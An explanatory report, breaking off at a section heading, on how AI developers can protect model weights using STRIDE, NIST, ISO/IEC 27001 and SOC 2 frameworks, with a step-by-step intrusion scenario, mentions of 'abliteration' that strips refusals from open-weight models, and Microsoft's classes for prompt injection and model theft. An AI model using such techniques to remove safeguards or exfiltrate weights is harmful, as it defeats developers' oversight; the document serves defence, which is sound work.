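# Security frameworks for AI developers: information disclosure, tampering, elevation of privilege and the protection of model weights

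## What do information disclosure, tampering and elevation of privilege mean for an AI developer?

Information disclosure, tampering and elevation of privilege are three of the six threat types in STRIDE, a classification Microsoft devised in 1999 that software teams still use to find weaknesses in a design. Information disclosure means secrets reach the wrong people. Tampering means someone alters records, programs or files without permission. Elevation of privilege means a person or program gains permissions that nobody granted. Every organisation that runs computers faces all three. At a company that trains AI models, they threaten customer data, source code and payroll, as well as the weights of its models, which few other organisations have.

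### Model weights and where the copies are

Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. A language model turns text into numbers, runs those numbers through a very long series of multiplications and additions, and produces the next piece of text. The weights are the numbers it multiplies and adds with, and training adjusts them repeatedly until the predictions improve. National Law Review reports that California's legislators similarly defined a model weight as a numerical parameter that training adjusts and that helps determine how inputs become outputs. OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024) describes weights as sequences of numbers in a file or series of files.

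Those files hold the result of everything the developer spent on data, research and computing. In a study of how to protect weights, the research organisation RAND (2024) cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. In December 2026, ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026), citing the Financial Times, put the investment behind the most powerful models in the billions. A thief avoids these costs and, according to RAND, needs only computing power and the model's architecture (the arrangement of its layers) to run the stolen model. The computing power cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens in 2024 (a token is a word or part of one), and the thief may be able to infer the architecture from the structure of the weights.

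The thief also escapes the developer's safeguards. Filters that screen requests, staff who review suspicious accounts and the power to ban a customer are all separate from the weights, so they don't protect a stolen copy. Training also teaches a model to refuse certain requests, but whoever holds the weights can undo that training. The evidence comes from models whose developers publish the weights, since anyone who downloads one has the same access as a thief. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes "abliteration", a process that stops a model from refusing, and reports that a search for the term on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, returned more than 8,000 models. Many of these are presumably variants of the same few models. Peter Garraghan, founder of the AI security company Mindgard, told CBS News that every open-weight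 model has an abliterated version. Garraghan has a product to sell and "every" may be an exaggeration, but the number of listings suggests that removing refusals is routine.

A developer has many copies of a model's weights to protect. During training, the system saves checkpoints, which are snapshots of the weights, so that a crash does not wipe out weeks of work. Finished models go into long-term storage and from there to inference servers, the machines that answer users' requests. Researchers load more copies for experiments. Fierce Network's *Model weights are the heart of AI's intelligence* lists the five settings in which RAND thinks weights need protection: training, research, internal deployment, deployment through a public API (the interface through which customers' programs send requests) and on-premises deployment.

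Partners hold copies too. Amazon's Bedrock service sells access to other companies' models. According to documentation from AWS, Amazon's cloud division, after a provider delivers a model, Amazon copies the provider's software into an account that Amazon owns and operates. Each provider has one such account per region but cannot access it, so the developer depends on Amazon's staff and security to protect those copies. RAND lists extra, less secure copies of sensitive data as one of 38 attack vectors, or routes by which someone could get at weights. A late checkpoint on a neglected research disk may be worth almost as much as the version that customers use.

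### What sets weights apart from other secrets

Companies have long guarded passwords, encryption keys and designs. The first difference with model weights is that they are far larger. According to RAND, the weights of frontier models, the most capable of their time, take up terabytes. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes.

Weights also have to be readable when they are used. A developer can encrypt them in storage, but the processor normally works with unencrypted numbers, so a machine must decrypt the file before the model can answer anything, and a great many machines need the file. The model also has to be online, because nearly all its usefulness comes from users sending it requests and researchers building on it. OpenAI regards this need for online availability as what separates weights from other high-value software assets. A cryptocurrency "cold wallet" can stay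 off the internet, and so can a root certificate authority, which holds the master keys behind secure websites.

The last difference is that a company can reset a leaked password or revoke a stolen certificate, but it cannot stop copied weights from working on someone else's hardware. RAND counted at least one case by 2024, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, and cited press reports about a Meta model and a Mistral model.

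Weights are in one respect easier to think about than a developer's other secrets. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) observed in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that the techniques and know-how that improve AI systems generally have no single digital form. A person can pass some of them on in a brief conversation. Weights take up terabytes and can't be shared that way, so it makes sense to ask exactly which files hold them and which accounts can read those files.

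### STRIDE and the three definitions

The letters in STRIDE stand for spoofing (pretending to be someone else), tampering, repudiation (denying an action when nobody can prove it), information disclosure, denial of service (making a system unusable) and elevation of privilege. Kohnfelder and Garg (1999) wrote the list in *The threats to our products* for Microsoft's product teams, who were then building Windows 2000 and Office. The paper appeared in an internal journal and, according to Adam Shostack's *20 Years of STRIDE*, was not public for more than a decade. Shostack, who later taught the method inside Microsoft, calls it revolutionary because it was the first to give structure to finding threats. Until then, experts mostly thought hard about a system and shared their results. With STRIDE, a team draws a diagram of how data moves through its product and considers which of the six threats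 apply to each element. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* still recommends this.

Kohnfelder and Garg distinguished between threats, vulnerabilities and attacks. A threat is something undesirable that could happen to a system, a vulnerability is the flaw that makes it possible, and an attack is what an intruder does to exploit the flaw. Theft of weights is therefore a threat to every developer, including one with no known vulnerability.

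Shostack published the commonly used definitions while at Microsoft, in a chart that pairs each threat with the property it violates. This report adds the examples from AI development.

| Threat | Shostack's definition | Property it violates | Example at an AI developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information disclosure | "Exposing information to someone not authorized to see it" | Confidentiality | An outsider downloads a checkpoint |
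| Tampering | "Modifying data or code" | Integrity | An intruder edits the list of people who may read checkpoints |
| Elevation of privilege | "Gain capabilities without proper authorization" | Authorisation | An ordinary account acquires administrator rights |

Confidentiality means that only people with permission can read something, and integrity means that it stays unchanged unless someone with permission changes it. Authorisation means that each account can do only what its owner is allowed to do.

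Tampering is modification without authority, though Shostack's definition is so short that it would also cover an engineer's ordinary edits. Kohnfelder and Garg add that a change counts whether or not anyone detects it. The two sources differ more on elevation of privilege. Kohnfelder and Garg's 1999 paper describes an unprivileged user who gains enough access "to completely compromise or destroy the entire system". Shostack's definition also covers smaller gains, so it suits an AI developer better. An account that gains read access to a single storage folder has not compromised the entire system, but if the folder holds the weights of an unreleased model, that access is enough to copy them.

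In security work, "disclosure" can mean either leaking information or reporting a flaw. Vulnerability disclosure is the practice of reporting a flaw to the people who can fix it, and often telling the public later. Suppose a storage server gives a model checkpoint to anyone who requests it. The server has an information disclosure vulnerability. An outside researcher who reports the problem to the developer is practicing vulnerability disclosure, which the developer should welcome.

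### One intrusion, step by step

Suppose a developer keeps its checkpoints in a storage system that only administrators of the training cluster may read. An attacker first targets one of the developer's engineers, who works on billing software and has no access to that system.

1. Malicious software on the engineer's laptop reads a session token, a string of characters that the browser keeps after login so that the engineer need not type a password on every page. The attacker presents the token from another machine, and the company's systems treat the attacker as the engineer. Reading the token was information disclosure. Using it is spoofing, which Microsoft defines as illegally accessing and then using another user's authentication information. So far the attacker can do only what the engineer could do.

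2. An internal tool keeps the list of role assignments, which records who is an administrator of what. The tool confirms that the person making a change has logged in, but a programmer forgot to make it check whether that person may edit this particular list. The attacker adds the engineer's account to the administrators of the training cluster. This is tampering, because a permission record now differs from what anyone with authority decided.

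3. The storage system consults the list, finds the account among the administrators and opens up. This is elevation of privilege. It may follow the edit by less than a second, and the two are really one event described from two sides: a record changed, and an account gained power. Kohnfelder and Garg use nearly the same case, an update to the administrators' group without an access check, as an example of elevation.

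4. The attacker copies the latest checkpoint to a computer outside the company. This is information disclosure again, now of the weights, and since the data has left the organisation's systems it is also exfiltration. An attacker who goes on to delete the log entries commits a second act of tampering, and makes repudiation possible as well.

Intrusions tend to follow this pattern because the account that is easiest to steal can seldom read the weights. The attacker has to acquire permissions along the way, and this often means altering the database records or configuration files that store them. Kohnfelder and Garg noted several of these dependencies in 1999, including that elevation of privilege can enable tampering and that either spoofing or elevation can expose private data. They warned that in sophisticated attacks one minor break-in leads to another, and that a system is typically no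 more secure than its weakest link.

In its rules for Windows, Microsoft rates a vulnerability at a higher class when an attacker can combine it with the system's normal, intended behaviour to reach that class. The storage system in step 3 worked as intended, so by the same reasoning the missing check in step 2 deserves the rating of what it leads to, although it looks like a small bug in an office tool. RAND similarly counted a step in an attack as a success if it brought the attacker closer to the weights, even if it did not deliver them.

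Stealing model weights sometimes involves only information disclosure. Microsoft's *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* (2023) gives the example of weights that an attacker steals through a misconfigured storage account. If the mistake leaves the file open to the whole internet, anyone can take it without a token, role or other special rights.

### Where the definitions strain

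All three definitions depend on what someone is authorised to do, and some of the losses a developer fears most involve people who had some kind of authorisation.

A researcher who is allowed to read the weights for work could copy them to a personal drive and sell them. This would involve neither spoofing nor elevation of privilege. Kohnfelder and Garg placed the nearest case they considered, the rogue administrator, outside the six categories, among threats that software alone cannot deal with, and admitted that "there is very little we can do". The theft would still be information disclosure, at the latest when the buyer opened the file. Whether it was already disclosure when the researcher made the copy would depend on what the company had permitted. Permission to use weights on company machines does not include permission to take them home, but the researcher could dispute this if the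 developer never wrote it down. California's wording fits the case better because it refers to unauthorised "modification or transfer" of unreleased weights and, according to the National Law Review's summary, covers internal actors. The experts RAND consulted generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk.

A customer who reconstructs a model from its answers is harder to classify. The usual method is distillation, training a new model on the responses of an old one. In September 2026, eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reported that US agencies had accused six China-based companies of doing this on a large scale. The customer may have had permission to read every answer, and distillation doesn't alter records, give any account new rights or move the weight file. Strictly speaking, it discloses no weights, although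 the developer loses some of what made them valuable. It is clearer to call this a loss of capabilities and to keep "theft of weights" for cases where someone obtains the weights themselves.

A developer that posts its weights for anyone to download has not suffered information disclosure, because everyone is authorised to have them. Yet strangers can remove the safeguards, and the developer cannot take the file back, just as after a theft. STRIDE classifies events by whether they were authorised, so the amount of harm has to be judged separately. RAND accordingly sees no value in securing particular copies of a model once it is public, and argues that the decision to publish should depend on whether the model's risks justify controlling access. Integrity still matters after publication, because someone could replace the file on the download page with an altered one. That would be tampering,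 and the people who run the altered file would bear the consequences.

### What Microsoft added for AI

In August 2023, Microsoft's security response centre, which rates the flaws that outsiders report, announced three new classes to supplement its conventional ones. In inference manipulation, an attacker changes the model's response to a particular request without changing the model, for instance by hiding instructions in a document that the model will read. Model manipulation covers poisoning, in which an attacker interferes with the training data, code or settings so that the finished model misbehaves. In inferential information disclosure, an attacker deduces a secret, such as training data, another user's inputs or the weights, whereas ordinary information disclosure reveals it directly.

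In a later, undated version of the list, Microsoft keeps inference manipulation and inferential information disclosure but drops the poisoning class. Altering a training dataset without permission is still tampering in the ordinary sense. In 2023 Microsoft included the extraction of system prompts, the standing instructions that a company gives its model, among the new vulnerability types, but it no longer considers this a vulnerability. Microsoft covers harmful content in a separate list, without severity ratings.

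The relevant entry for weights is "model theft", a type of inferential information disclosure that covers inferring or extracting a model's architecture or weights. Microsoft's example is an attacker who builds a functionally equivalent copy using only the model's responses, so reconstruction counts as disclosure. The severity is critical if the owner has classified the weights as confidential, important if they are classified as "general", and low if they are already public.

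These additions concern attacks through the model's inputs and outputs. In its 2023 announcement, Microsoft classifies theft of weights directly from storage as information disclosure and changes to stored weights as tampering, the existing classes that also apply to a customer database. Microsoft did not add a new kind of elevation of privilege either. The closest equivalent is the top rating for prompt injection, which Microsoft reserves for cases where planted instructions let an attacker take another user's data, or perform privileged actions on that user's behalf, without the user clicking on anything.

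## Which existing security frameworks can a developer adopt, and how?

Model weights face the same classes of threat as a customer database, so a developer can begin with the security frameworks that other companies already use. Some of these set goals, others list safeguards or describe how to run and audit a security programme, and a few catalogue what attackers do. A large developer normally uses several together.

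### The kinds of framework

The broadest framework is the Cybersecurity Framework 2.0, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2024. It lists outcomes under six headings: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. One outcome is that permissions follow "least privilege", meaning each person or program has only the access its work requires. NIST does not prescribe how to achieve these outcomes. To adopt the framework, a company lists the outcomes it achieves now and the ones it wants to achieve, then plans how to achieve those that are missing.

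This helps managers set priorities, but an engineer configuring a storage server needs the more detailed guidance in a control catalogue. A control is a specific technical or organisational safeguard. NIST's catalogue, Special Publication (SP) 800-53, contains more than a thousand controls and refinements of controls, each with a short label, such as AC-6 for least privilege. US federal agencies must use the catalogue, and anyone else may. The CIS Controls, from the non-profit Center for Internet Security, are a much shorter set of 153 safeguards. The Center recommends 56 of them as a minimum for every organisation.

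ISO/IEC 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. An organisation that follows it decides which parts of its business to include, assesses their risks, chooses controls, audits itself and fixes the problems it finds. SOC 2 is a type of audit report. An accounting firm examines the controls a company has described and gives an opinion on whether they meet criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants.

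Two frameworks cover how companies write and build software. NIST's SP 800-218 lists secure development practices, and its 2024 companion, SP 800-218A, adds practices for generative AI, including protecting weights from unauthorised access and changes. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) sets levels of assurance for the build process, so that a company can check whether the program it runs came from the code it reviewed.

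The last kind of framework describes attacks. MITRE, a US non-profit, maintains ATT&CK, a catalogue of techniques that intruders have used, and ATLAS, its counterpart for attacks on AI systems. Security teams use them to decide which threats to plan for and how to test their defences.

| Framework | Information disclosure | Tampering | Elevation of privilege |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity Framework 2.0 | Outcomes for the confidentiality of data in storage, in transit and in use | Outcomes for the integrity of the same data | Outcome that permissions follow least privilege |
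| SP 800-53 | Controls on encryption and network boundaries | Controls on changes and integrity checks | Controls on access and privileges |
| CIS Controls | Safeguards for data protection | Safeguards for configuration and logs | Safeguards for accounts and access |
| ISO/IEC 27001 | Risk process, plus controls on data leakage and encryption | Risk process, plus controls on changes and logs | Risk process, plus controls on privileged access |
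| SOC 2 | Auditor's opinion on the company's access controls | Auditor's opinion on its control of changes | Auditor's opinion on how it assigns roles |
| SP 800-218 and 218A | Practices for protecting code and weights | Practices for checking that code and releases are genuine | Code review and testing that can find missing permission checks |
| SLSA | Little | Verifiable record of how a program was built | Little |
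| ATT&CK and ATLAS | Techniques for collecting and exfiltrating data | Techniques for altering data, accounts and models | Techniques for gaining privileges |

Other industries have long faced the choice between setting security goals and prescribing safeguards. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a RAND report, compares seven US programmes that hold companies to security standards in fields such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. Prescriptive rules were clearer and easier to enforce, but some of the experts interviewed for the report found them too rigid, and one warned that companies treat them as boxes to tick. Goals suited organisations with varied sites and encouraged them to think about security, but required capable staff and an overseer able to judge each company's plan. Many of the programmes combined the two.

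A mixture also makes sense for AI developers. Research clusters differ so much between companies that one rulebook for everything would fit badly. Prescriptive rules make more sense for the few systems that hold weights, because an attacker needs to steal only one copy, and Mitch and colleagues found such rules most often where a failure would have serious consequences.

*AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman et al., 2025) lists published mappings that connect SP 800-53 to the Cybersecurity Framework, ISO/IEC 27001 and the CIS Controls. A developer using several of these frameworks can therefore implement a safeguard once and record it under each.

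### What the Frontier Model Forum recommends

The Frontier Model Forum's *Foundational Security Practices*, a brief from July 2024, is close to a joint position among the leading developers on which frameworks to use. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Forum as an industry body in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The brief draws on member companies' publications and on discussions with their security staff.

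The Forum suggests that developers consider the Cybersecurity Framework 2.0, SP 800-218, SP 800-218A and SLSA. It recommends standards such as the CIS Controls for a minimum level of security, and independent audits even where no law requires them. It advises companies that already comply with ISO/IEC 27001 or SOC 2 to build on that work. For model weights, it recommends strong encryption in storage and in transit, and licence terms that extend the developer's security controls to any company that distributes the model. It also recommends that security-critical tasks require two or more administrators acting together.

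The Forum's advice is sound but commits developers to little. The Forum presents it as a starting point that may not apply to every firm, and does not say how much protection is enough or which attackers a developer should be able to stop. Its list omits SP 800-53, the most detailed of the catalogues. The Forum also promised further briefs on practices unique to frontier models. Its *Publications* page lists later briefs on distillation and on the security of AI agents, but none whose title concerns protecting stored weights.

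### Adopting a framework step by step

The procedure below follows the general order of NIST's risk management process, and ISO/IEC 27001 leads to much the same work.

The developer first makes an inventory. For weights, this covers every checkpoint, backup, experimental version and partner's copy, as well as the systems that can give access to them, such as the login service, the encryption key store, the cluster's job scheduler and the tool that records who is an administrator. An inventory of the files alone would have missed the tool that the intruder exploited in the example of the billing engineer.

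Next, the developer rates how sensitive each item is. US agencies rate items low, moderate or high, depending on whether a failure would cause limited, serious, or severe or catastrophic harm. They rate confidentiality, integrity and availability separately. An unreleased frontier model would rate high for confidentiality. A model that anyone can download would rate low for confidentiality but could rate high for integrity. A system that controls access should get the same rating as the most sensitive item it gives access to.

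A developer uses the ratings to choose a baseline, which is a ready-made set of controls. SP 800-53 has low, moderate and high baselines. Different systems within a company can use different baselines. For example, a developer can put the systems that hold or unlock weights in a separate environment with the high baseline and run the payroll system on a lower one. This only works if the boundary between them is enforced, since an intruder who can cross it from an ordinary laptop has to defeat only the weaker controls.

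No baseline fits exactly, so the developer then tailors the one it has chosen. According to NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases*, an organisation can select controls from the catalogue, modify them, add implementation guidance and set the values that NIST has left blank. A poorly chosen value can weaken a control. For example, the control on ending sessions lets each organisation decide which conditions end one. A company that chose thirty days of inactivity would satisfy the wording but leave a stolen token useful for a month.

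An overlay is the result of a community doing this tailoring once for a whole type of system. NIST's (2026) outline for one overlay applies least privilege to "users, services, models, and pipelines". A developer that gave its staff minimal access but let every automated training job read all the checkpoints would not meet that version of the control. The outline also lists "prevent exfiltration", a control that is in none of the three baselines. Even the high baseline, adopted unchanged, therefore includes no specific control against the removal of weights from a developer's network.

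Each control then needs a named owner who is responsible for keeping it working and has the authority to do so. Choosing an owner is simple for a central login service. It is harder for research storage, which a central team may run while individual research groups decide who gets access, and harder still where a cloud provider holds a copy. The Forum recommends access schemes that clearly separate the roles of the model's provider and its distributor. The contract is the natural place to record those roles.

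After that, someone other than the owner assesses whether the controls work. NIST's assessment guides describe three methods: examining documents and settings, interviewing staff, and testing the controls themselves. A senior manager then decides whether to accept the remaining risk or hold the system back until the owners fix the worst gaps.

Finally, the developer monitors the controls, because a correct setup soon becomes outdated as engineers add clusters, people change jobs and keep their old permissions, and partners receive new copies. A new model's weights may also need a higher rating than the storage system was set up for if tests show that the model is much more capable of helping with cyberattacks than the last one. Frontier developers release models several times a year, so an annual review alone would come too late.

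### From a stolen token to evidence

The following example applies this process to one threat: "An outsider uses a session token stolen from a researcher's laptop to copy a checkpoint of an unreleased model to a machine outside the company." Unlike the billing engineer in the earlier example, this researcher is allowed to read checkpoints, so the attacker does not need to change any permissions. The security team can use ATT&CK's entries on stealing browser session cookies and on reusing them to look up how earlier intruders did this.

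The attack succeeds only if several things go wrong. The table matches each with SP 800-53 controls, a decision the developer might make when tailoring them, and the evidence an assessor could inspect. The values are illustrative.

| What goes wrong | Control | Developer's decision | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The token works on the attacker's machine | Session authenticity and session termination (SC-23, AC-12) | Tokens for checkpoint storage work only on the device that received them and expire after an hour | Settings of the login service, and a test in which the assessor tries a token on another machine |
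| The account can read every checkpoint | Least privilege (AC-6) | Researchers can read only their own project's checkpoints, and access lapses after 30 days | The current access list, set against approved requests |
| The storage network sends the file to an unknown address | Prevent exfiltration (SC-7(10)) | The network connects only to approved destinations, and staff test this every quarter | Firewall rules, and the result of the last attempt to send out a dummy file |
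| Nobody notices | System monitoring and log review (SI-4, AU-6) | Unusually large reads alert staff on duty | The log of the dummy-file test, with the time of the alert and of the response |

Some of this evidence is much stronger than the rest. A written policy that tokens expire after an hour shows only what the company intended. The settings show what the login service should do on the day of the inspection, and the test on another machine shows what it actually does. An assessor should also ask whether the test covered every place checkpoints are stored, because a strict rule on the main storage system doesn't protect copies on an old research disk that accepts any employee's token.

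Tracing the threat in this way also shows the limits of each control. If the attacker's software stays on the researcher's laptop and sends its requests from there, tying the token to the device doesn't stop them, because they come from the right device. The narrow permissions, the limits on outbound connections and the alert still apply. A developer that had only tied tokens to devices would find this gap by writing down the steps, before an intrusion exposed it.

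### Starting from a stricter set

For unreleased weights, Barrett and colleagues recommend the Cybersecurity Framework or an approximate equivalent as a general guideline, and also point to the stricter controls in SP 800-172 and the high baseline of SP 800-53. The high baseline has 370 controls and refinements, compared with 287 in the moderate one. The additions include monitoring accounts for unusual use and keeping logs on a separate system, where an intruder who controls the first machine cannot simply delete them. Both measures would help against the attacks described so far.

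NIST wrote SP 800-172 for the narrower purpose of protecting controlled unclassified information, which is government information that is sensitive but not secret, when a contractor or other outside organisation holds it. It supplements the ordinary requirements in SP 800-171 for information connected with critical programmes or high-value assets. NIST published the final text of Revision 3 on 13 May 2026, replacing the 2021 edition and expanding the requirements on access, network segmentation, asset management and supplier security.

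The law firm Wiley, in *Contractors Should Prepare as NIST Finalizes Enhanced Security Requirements* (2026), counted 80 new controls, 12 withdrawn and 12 with significant changes in NIST's enhanced security requirements. The requirements are meant to counter advanced persistent threats, which are attackers with the expertise and resources to combine hacking with deception and physical methods, generally on behalf of a state. Under this strategy, an organisation makes its systems hard to penetrate, limits the damage an intruder can do, and builds systems that can keep working and recover during an attack.

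The argument for using SP 800-172 is that frontier weights attract the same attackers as defence secrets. SP 800-172 also fills gaps in the high baseline of SP 800-53. Its 2021 edition already included dual authorisation, which requires two authorised people to approve a critical operation. None of the SP 800-53 baselines requires dual authorisation for access.

A developer has reasons not to adopt all of *Enhanced Security Requirements for Protecting Controlled Unclassified Information* (Pillitteri and Ross, 2026). A commercial model's weights are not normally government information, so the publication doesn't bind the developer, and it wasn't designed for files that thousands of processors must read at once. Even for government information, it lets each agency choose which requirements to apply, based on the agency's needs and risk assessments. The US Department of War selected 24 requirements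 from the 2021 edition for the top level of its contractor certification programme, and has yet to adopt Revision 3.

A developer could reasonably do something similar by applying the high baseline to the systems that hold or unlock weights and adding the parts of SP 800-172 that address threats it has written down. Researchers build their tools around whatever access they have, so starting with the moderate baseline and tightening it later would take less work at first but would mean rebuilding those tools when access is removed.

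### What a certificate or audit report covers

Customers often ask a developer for an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate or a SOC 2 report. The ISO certificate means that an outside body checked how the organisation manages security, within a stated scope, and found that it met the standard. The standard's annex lists 93 controls, and the organisation's Statement of Applicability records which of them it applies and why it excludes any others. *What Certifications Anthropic Holds*, Claude Implementation's guide for business customers, advises them to check the certificate's scope and request this statement.

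A SOC 2 Type I report covers whether controls are in place at a single point in time, and a Type II report covers whether they worked over a period, typically 6 to 12 months, according to TrustAtlas' *AI vendors with SOC 2 Type I attestation*. Type II is therefore better evidence. However, the auditor tests the controls the company has described for the system it has chosen, usually on a sample of cases, and does not try to break in as a foreign intelligence service would.

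Developers often define the scope of an audit by product. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026) lists which products each audit covers, and ChatGPT Business is among those covered by ISO/IEC 27001. According to OpenAI, its compliance with the payment card industry's standard covers only the components of ChatGPT that support delegated payments, and its entry in the Cloud Security Alliance's registry is at Level One, which is a self-assessment. Anthropic lists ISO/IEC 27001 and both types of SOC 2 report in an article about its commercial products, such as Claude for Work and its API.

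A list of the products an audit covered doesn't show whether the auditor examined the cluster where the next model is being trained. A developer may leave that cluster out because the customers who request these reports want to know what happens to their own data, which may never reach it, and because a smaller scope makes an audit cheaper and easier to pass. A SOC 2 report can also exclude a cloud provider's controls, which matters if the developer trains on that provider's machines. A company could therefore have a clean report on its chatbot while keeping unreleased checkpoints on a system that no auditor had examined. A reader can rule this out by checking whether the scope statement or system description names the training clusters, checkpoint storage and research environments.

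OpenAI also has an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, which covers its models as well as its products. Security is one part of the standard, which deals with managing AI responsibly, so the certificate cannot replace an audit of how the company protects weights.

Experience in other industries suggests that independent checks are worth having despite these limits. Mitch and colleagues describe how the US health department at first relied mainly on health care providers to assess themselves. When it began auditing a sample, it found widespread non-compliance, and many organisations lacked basic safeguards. The defence department let contractors vouch for their own security until audits in 2019 found missing multifactor authentication and poor handling of vulnerabilities.

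Outside checks can fail too. Companies that handle payment cards must pass automated scans, but researchers found that some scanners missed known vulnerabilities, and companies with serious weaknesses sometimes received certificates. A good test matters as much as an independent tester. For model weights, a report that included the results of attempts to copy a dummy checkpoint would be more informative than a longer report on policies.

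### Guidance written for AI

Much of NIST's newer guidance on AI is unfinished, and its terminology has changed. Under an executive order of 29 September 2026, US agencies write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". According to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*, the new term covers the same technologies as the legal definition of AI, and agencies don't have to revise older documents. Not every agency had switched by December, according to Giella's *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (2026). In these documents, the term does not mean a machine that surpasses human ability, and one of NIST's examples is software that screens job applications.

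The project closest to a developer's needs is a series of overlays that adapt SP 800-53 to AI systems. On 20 October 2026, NIST renamed it from COSAiS to COSIS, short for Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* names model weights among the components that the series will address and lists five planned uses. Four are for organisations that use or adapt generative systems, predictive systems, single agents or groups of agents, and the fifth is "Security Controls for SI Developers".

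None of the overlays is final. In January 2026, NIST published an outline of the overlay for predictive systems and planned to release a full draft, along with an introductory volume, by the end of June. The project page, last updated in October, lists nothing newer than the outline. The overlay for developers is scheduled for later, and NIST intended to finish the series in 2027 if it had the resources.

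NIST's outline assumes that an organisation has rated its AI systems as moderate and has implemented the moderate baseline. This seems reasonable for software that predicts when a machine will need repairs, but the theft of a frontier model's weights could do far more harm than a moderate rating implies. NIST invited comments on the assumption and said it would revisit it. If the assumption stays, a frontier developer would have to add the high baseline's controls before applying the overlay.

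NIST says the developer overlay is meant to map SP 800-53 controls to the practices in SP 800-218A, which is final, and to its draft guidance on managing the misuse of powerful models. A developer can map the controls to SP 800-218A now, since both documents are available.

NIST is also adapting its Cybersecurity Framework to AI. The *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a preliminary draft released in December, is organised by the framework's outcomes. It covers securing AI systems, defending against attacks that use AI, and using AI for defence. NIST planned a fuller public draft for 2026 and held working sessions in April and May. In November, the project's page, now titled *Cyber SI Profile*, still gave the status as "Reviewing Comments".

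Developers who want finished guidance can adopt the UK government's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, published in January 2025. Its 13 principles cover the stages from design to the disposal of old models. ETSI, a European standards organisation, turned the code into a technical specification that year and then into a European Standard, EN 304 223. Developers who follow the standard keep an inventory of their assets, control access to models and training systems, and separate the environments where they develop and adjust models. These are baseline requirements for all kinds of AI, so a frontier developer should treat them as a minimum.

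The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, released its AI Controls Matrix in July 2025. It has 243 control objectives in 18 areas, which the Alliance links to threats including model theft. The matrix is more detailed than the UK code and comes with mappings to other standards, including ISO/IEC 27001. The Alliance wrote it mainly for companies that build and sell AI services in the cloud, so it suits a developer's customer-facing systems better than a research cluster.

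## How can model weights be kept secret while they are stored and used?

Ordinary encryption and access rules protect a weight file well while it is stored or sent over a network, but much less once the model is running. A developer therefore has to know which protections end when the model is loaded and what can replace them.

### Fewer copies and fewer readers

Control CM-12 (information location) in SP 800-53 covers the inventory of weights and also requires an organisation to record which machines process the information and who has access. RAND's list of controls for model weights includes a central inventory of production models, but production models are the easiest to find. A training run that saves a checkpoint every four hours for three months produces more than 500 copies of the weights, few of which the team will need after the run.

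An inventory lets the developer delete what it no longer needs. Expiry dates on checkpoints make deletion the default, so a researcher has to give a reason for keeping one. RAND also recommends regular backups, but each backup is another copy to guard. A few backups of the final model are easier to justify than automatic backups of every research disk.

The next control, AC-3 (access enforcement), requires a system to check each request against approved permissions. The storage system in the billing engineer example did this correctly, but the intruder had already altered the access list. AC-3 is therefore only as reliable as that list, and a short list is easier to check.

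The list of accounts that can read the weights can be much shorter than the list of people who work with the model. RAND points out that most uses of weights don't require flexible read access to the whole file, so a developer can put a copy-resistant interface in front of it. A researcher submits a job to a service, which loads the weights, runs the job and returns the results. The researcher's account has no permission to read the file, so an attacker who steals the researcher's session token can run the model but can't download it. A few service accounts and administrators still need to read the file, but the developer can monitor them much more closely than it could monitor several hundred researchers.

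### Encryption and keys

SC-28 covers information in storage (at rest), and SC-8 covers information in transit. Each has a refinement that requires encryption, and the moderate and high baselines include both controls and both refinements. With SC-28, a thief who takes a disk or backup holding the weight file gets unreadable data. SC-8 protects the file as it moves from storage to the cluster, between data centres and to a cloud partner.

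The protection SC-28 provides depends on where decryption happens. Many storage services automatically decrypt a file for any request they accept. If an engineer accidentally opens a folder on such a service to the internet, as in Microsoft's example of a misconfigured storage account, anyone who requests the weights receives them decrypted, even if the developer encrypts all its checkpoints. The mistake does less damage if reading the file requires separate permission to use its key.

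SC-12 covers how an organisation creates, distributes, stores and destroys keys. A common arrangement uses two layers:

1. A random data key encrypts the weight file.
2. A second key, the wrapping key, encrypts the data key. The encrypted data key can then sit next to the file.
3. The wrapping key stays inside a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that uses keys on request but does not release them.
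4. A server that needs the weights sends the encrypted data key to the key service. The service checks the server's permission, has the module decrypt the data key, and returns it.

Keeping encrypted weights in a storage system and their keys in a separate key service separates duties, because an administrator of only one system doesn't have both the file and the key. Encryption also makes deletion more reliable. If each checkpoint has its own data key, destroying every copy of that key makes every encrypted copy of the checkpoint useless, including copies missing from the inventory.

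This arrangement also concentrates the risk in the data key. An attacker who already has the encrypted file needs to get only that key out of the company, and it is typically just 32 bytes long. The SC-28(3) enhancement in SP 800-53 requires protected storage for keys, but none of the baselines includes it. A developer should add it for weights, and can also require two administrators to approve any change to the rules on who may use a key.

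The last standard control is logging. AU-2 requires an organisation to decide which events to record, and AU-12 requires its systems to record them. Many systems log changes to a file but not reads, because reads are frequent. For weights, reads are the events that matter, and a useful log shows which account read which checkpoint, how many bytes it took and where it sent them. The key service's log is also useful, because nobody can decrypt a stored checkpoint without requesting its key, but it doesn't show what a server did with the weights afterwards.

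### Why encryption at rest is not enough

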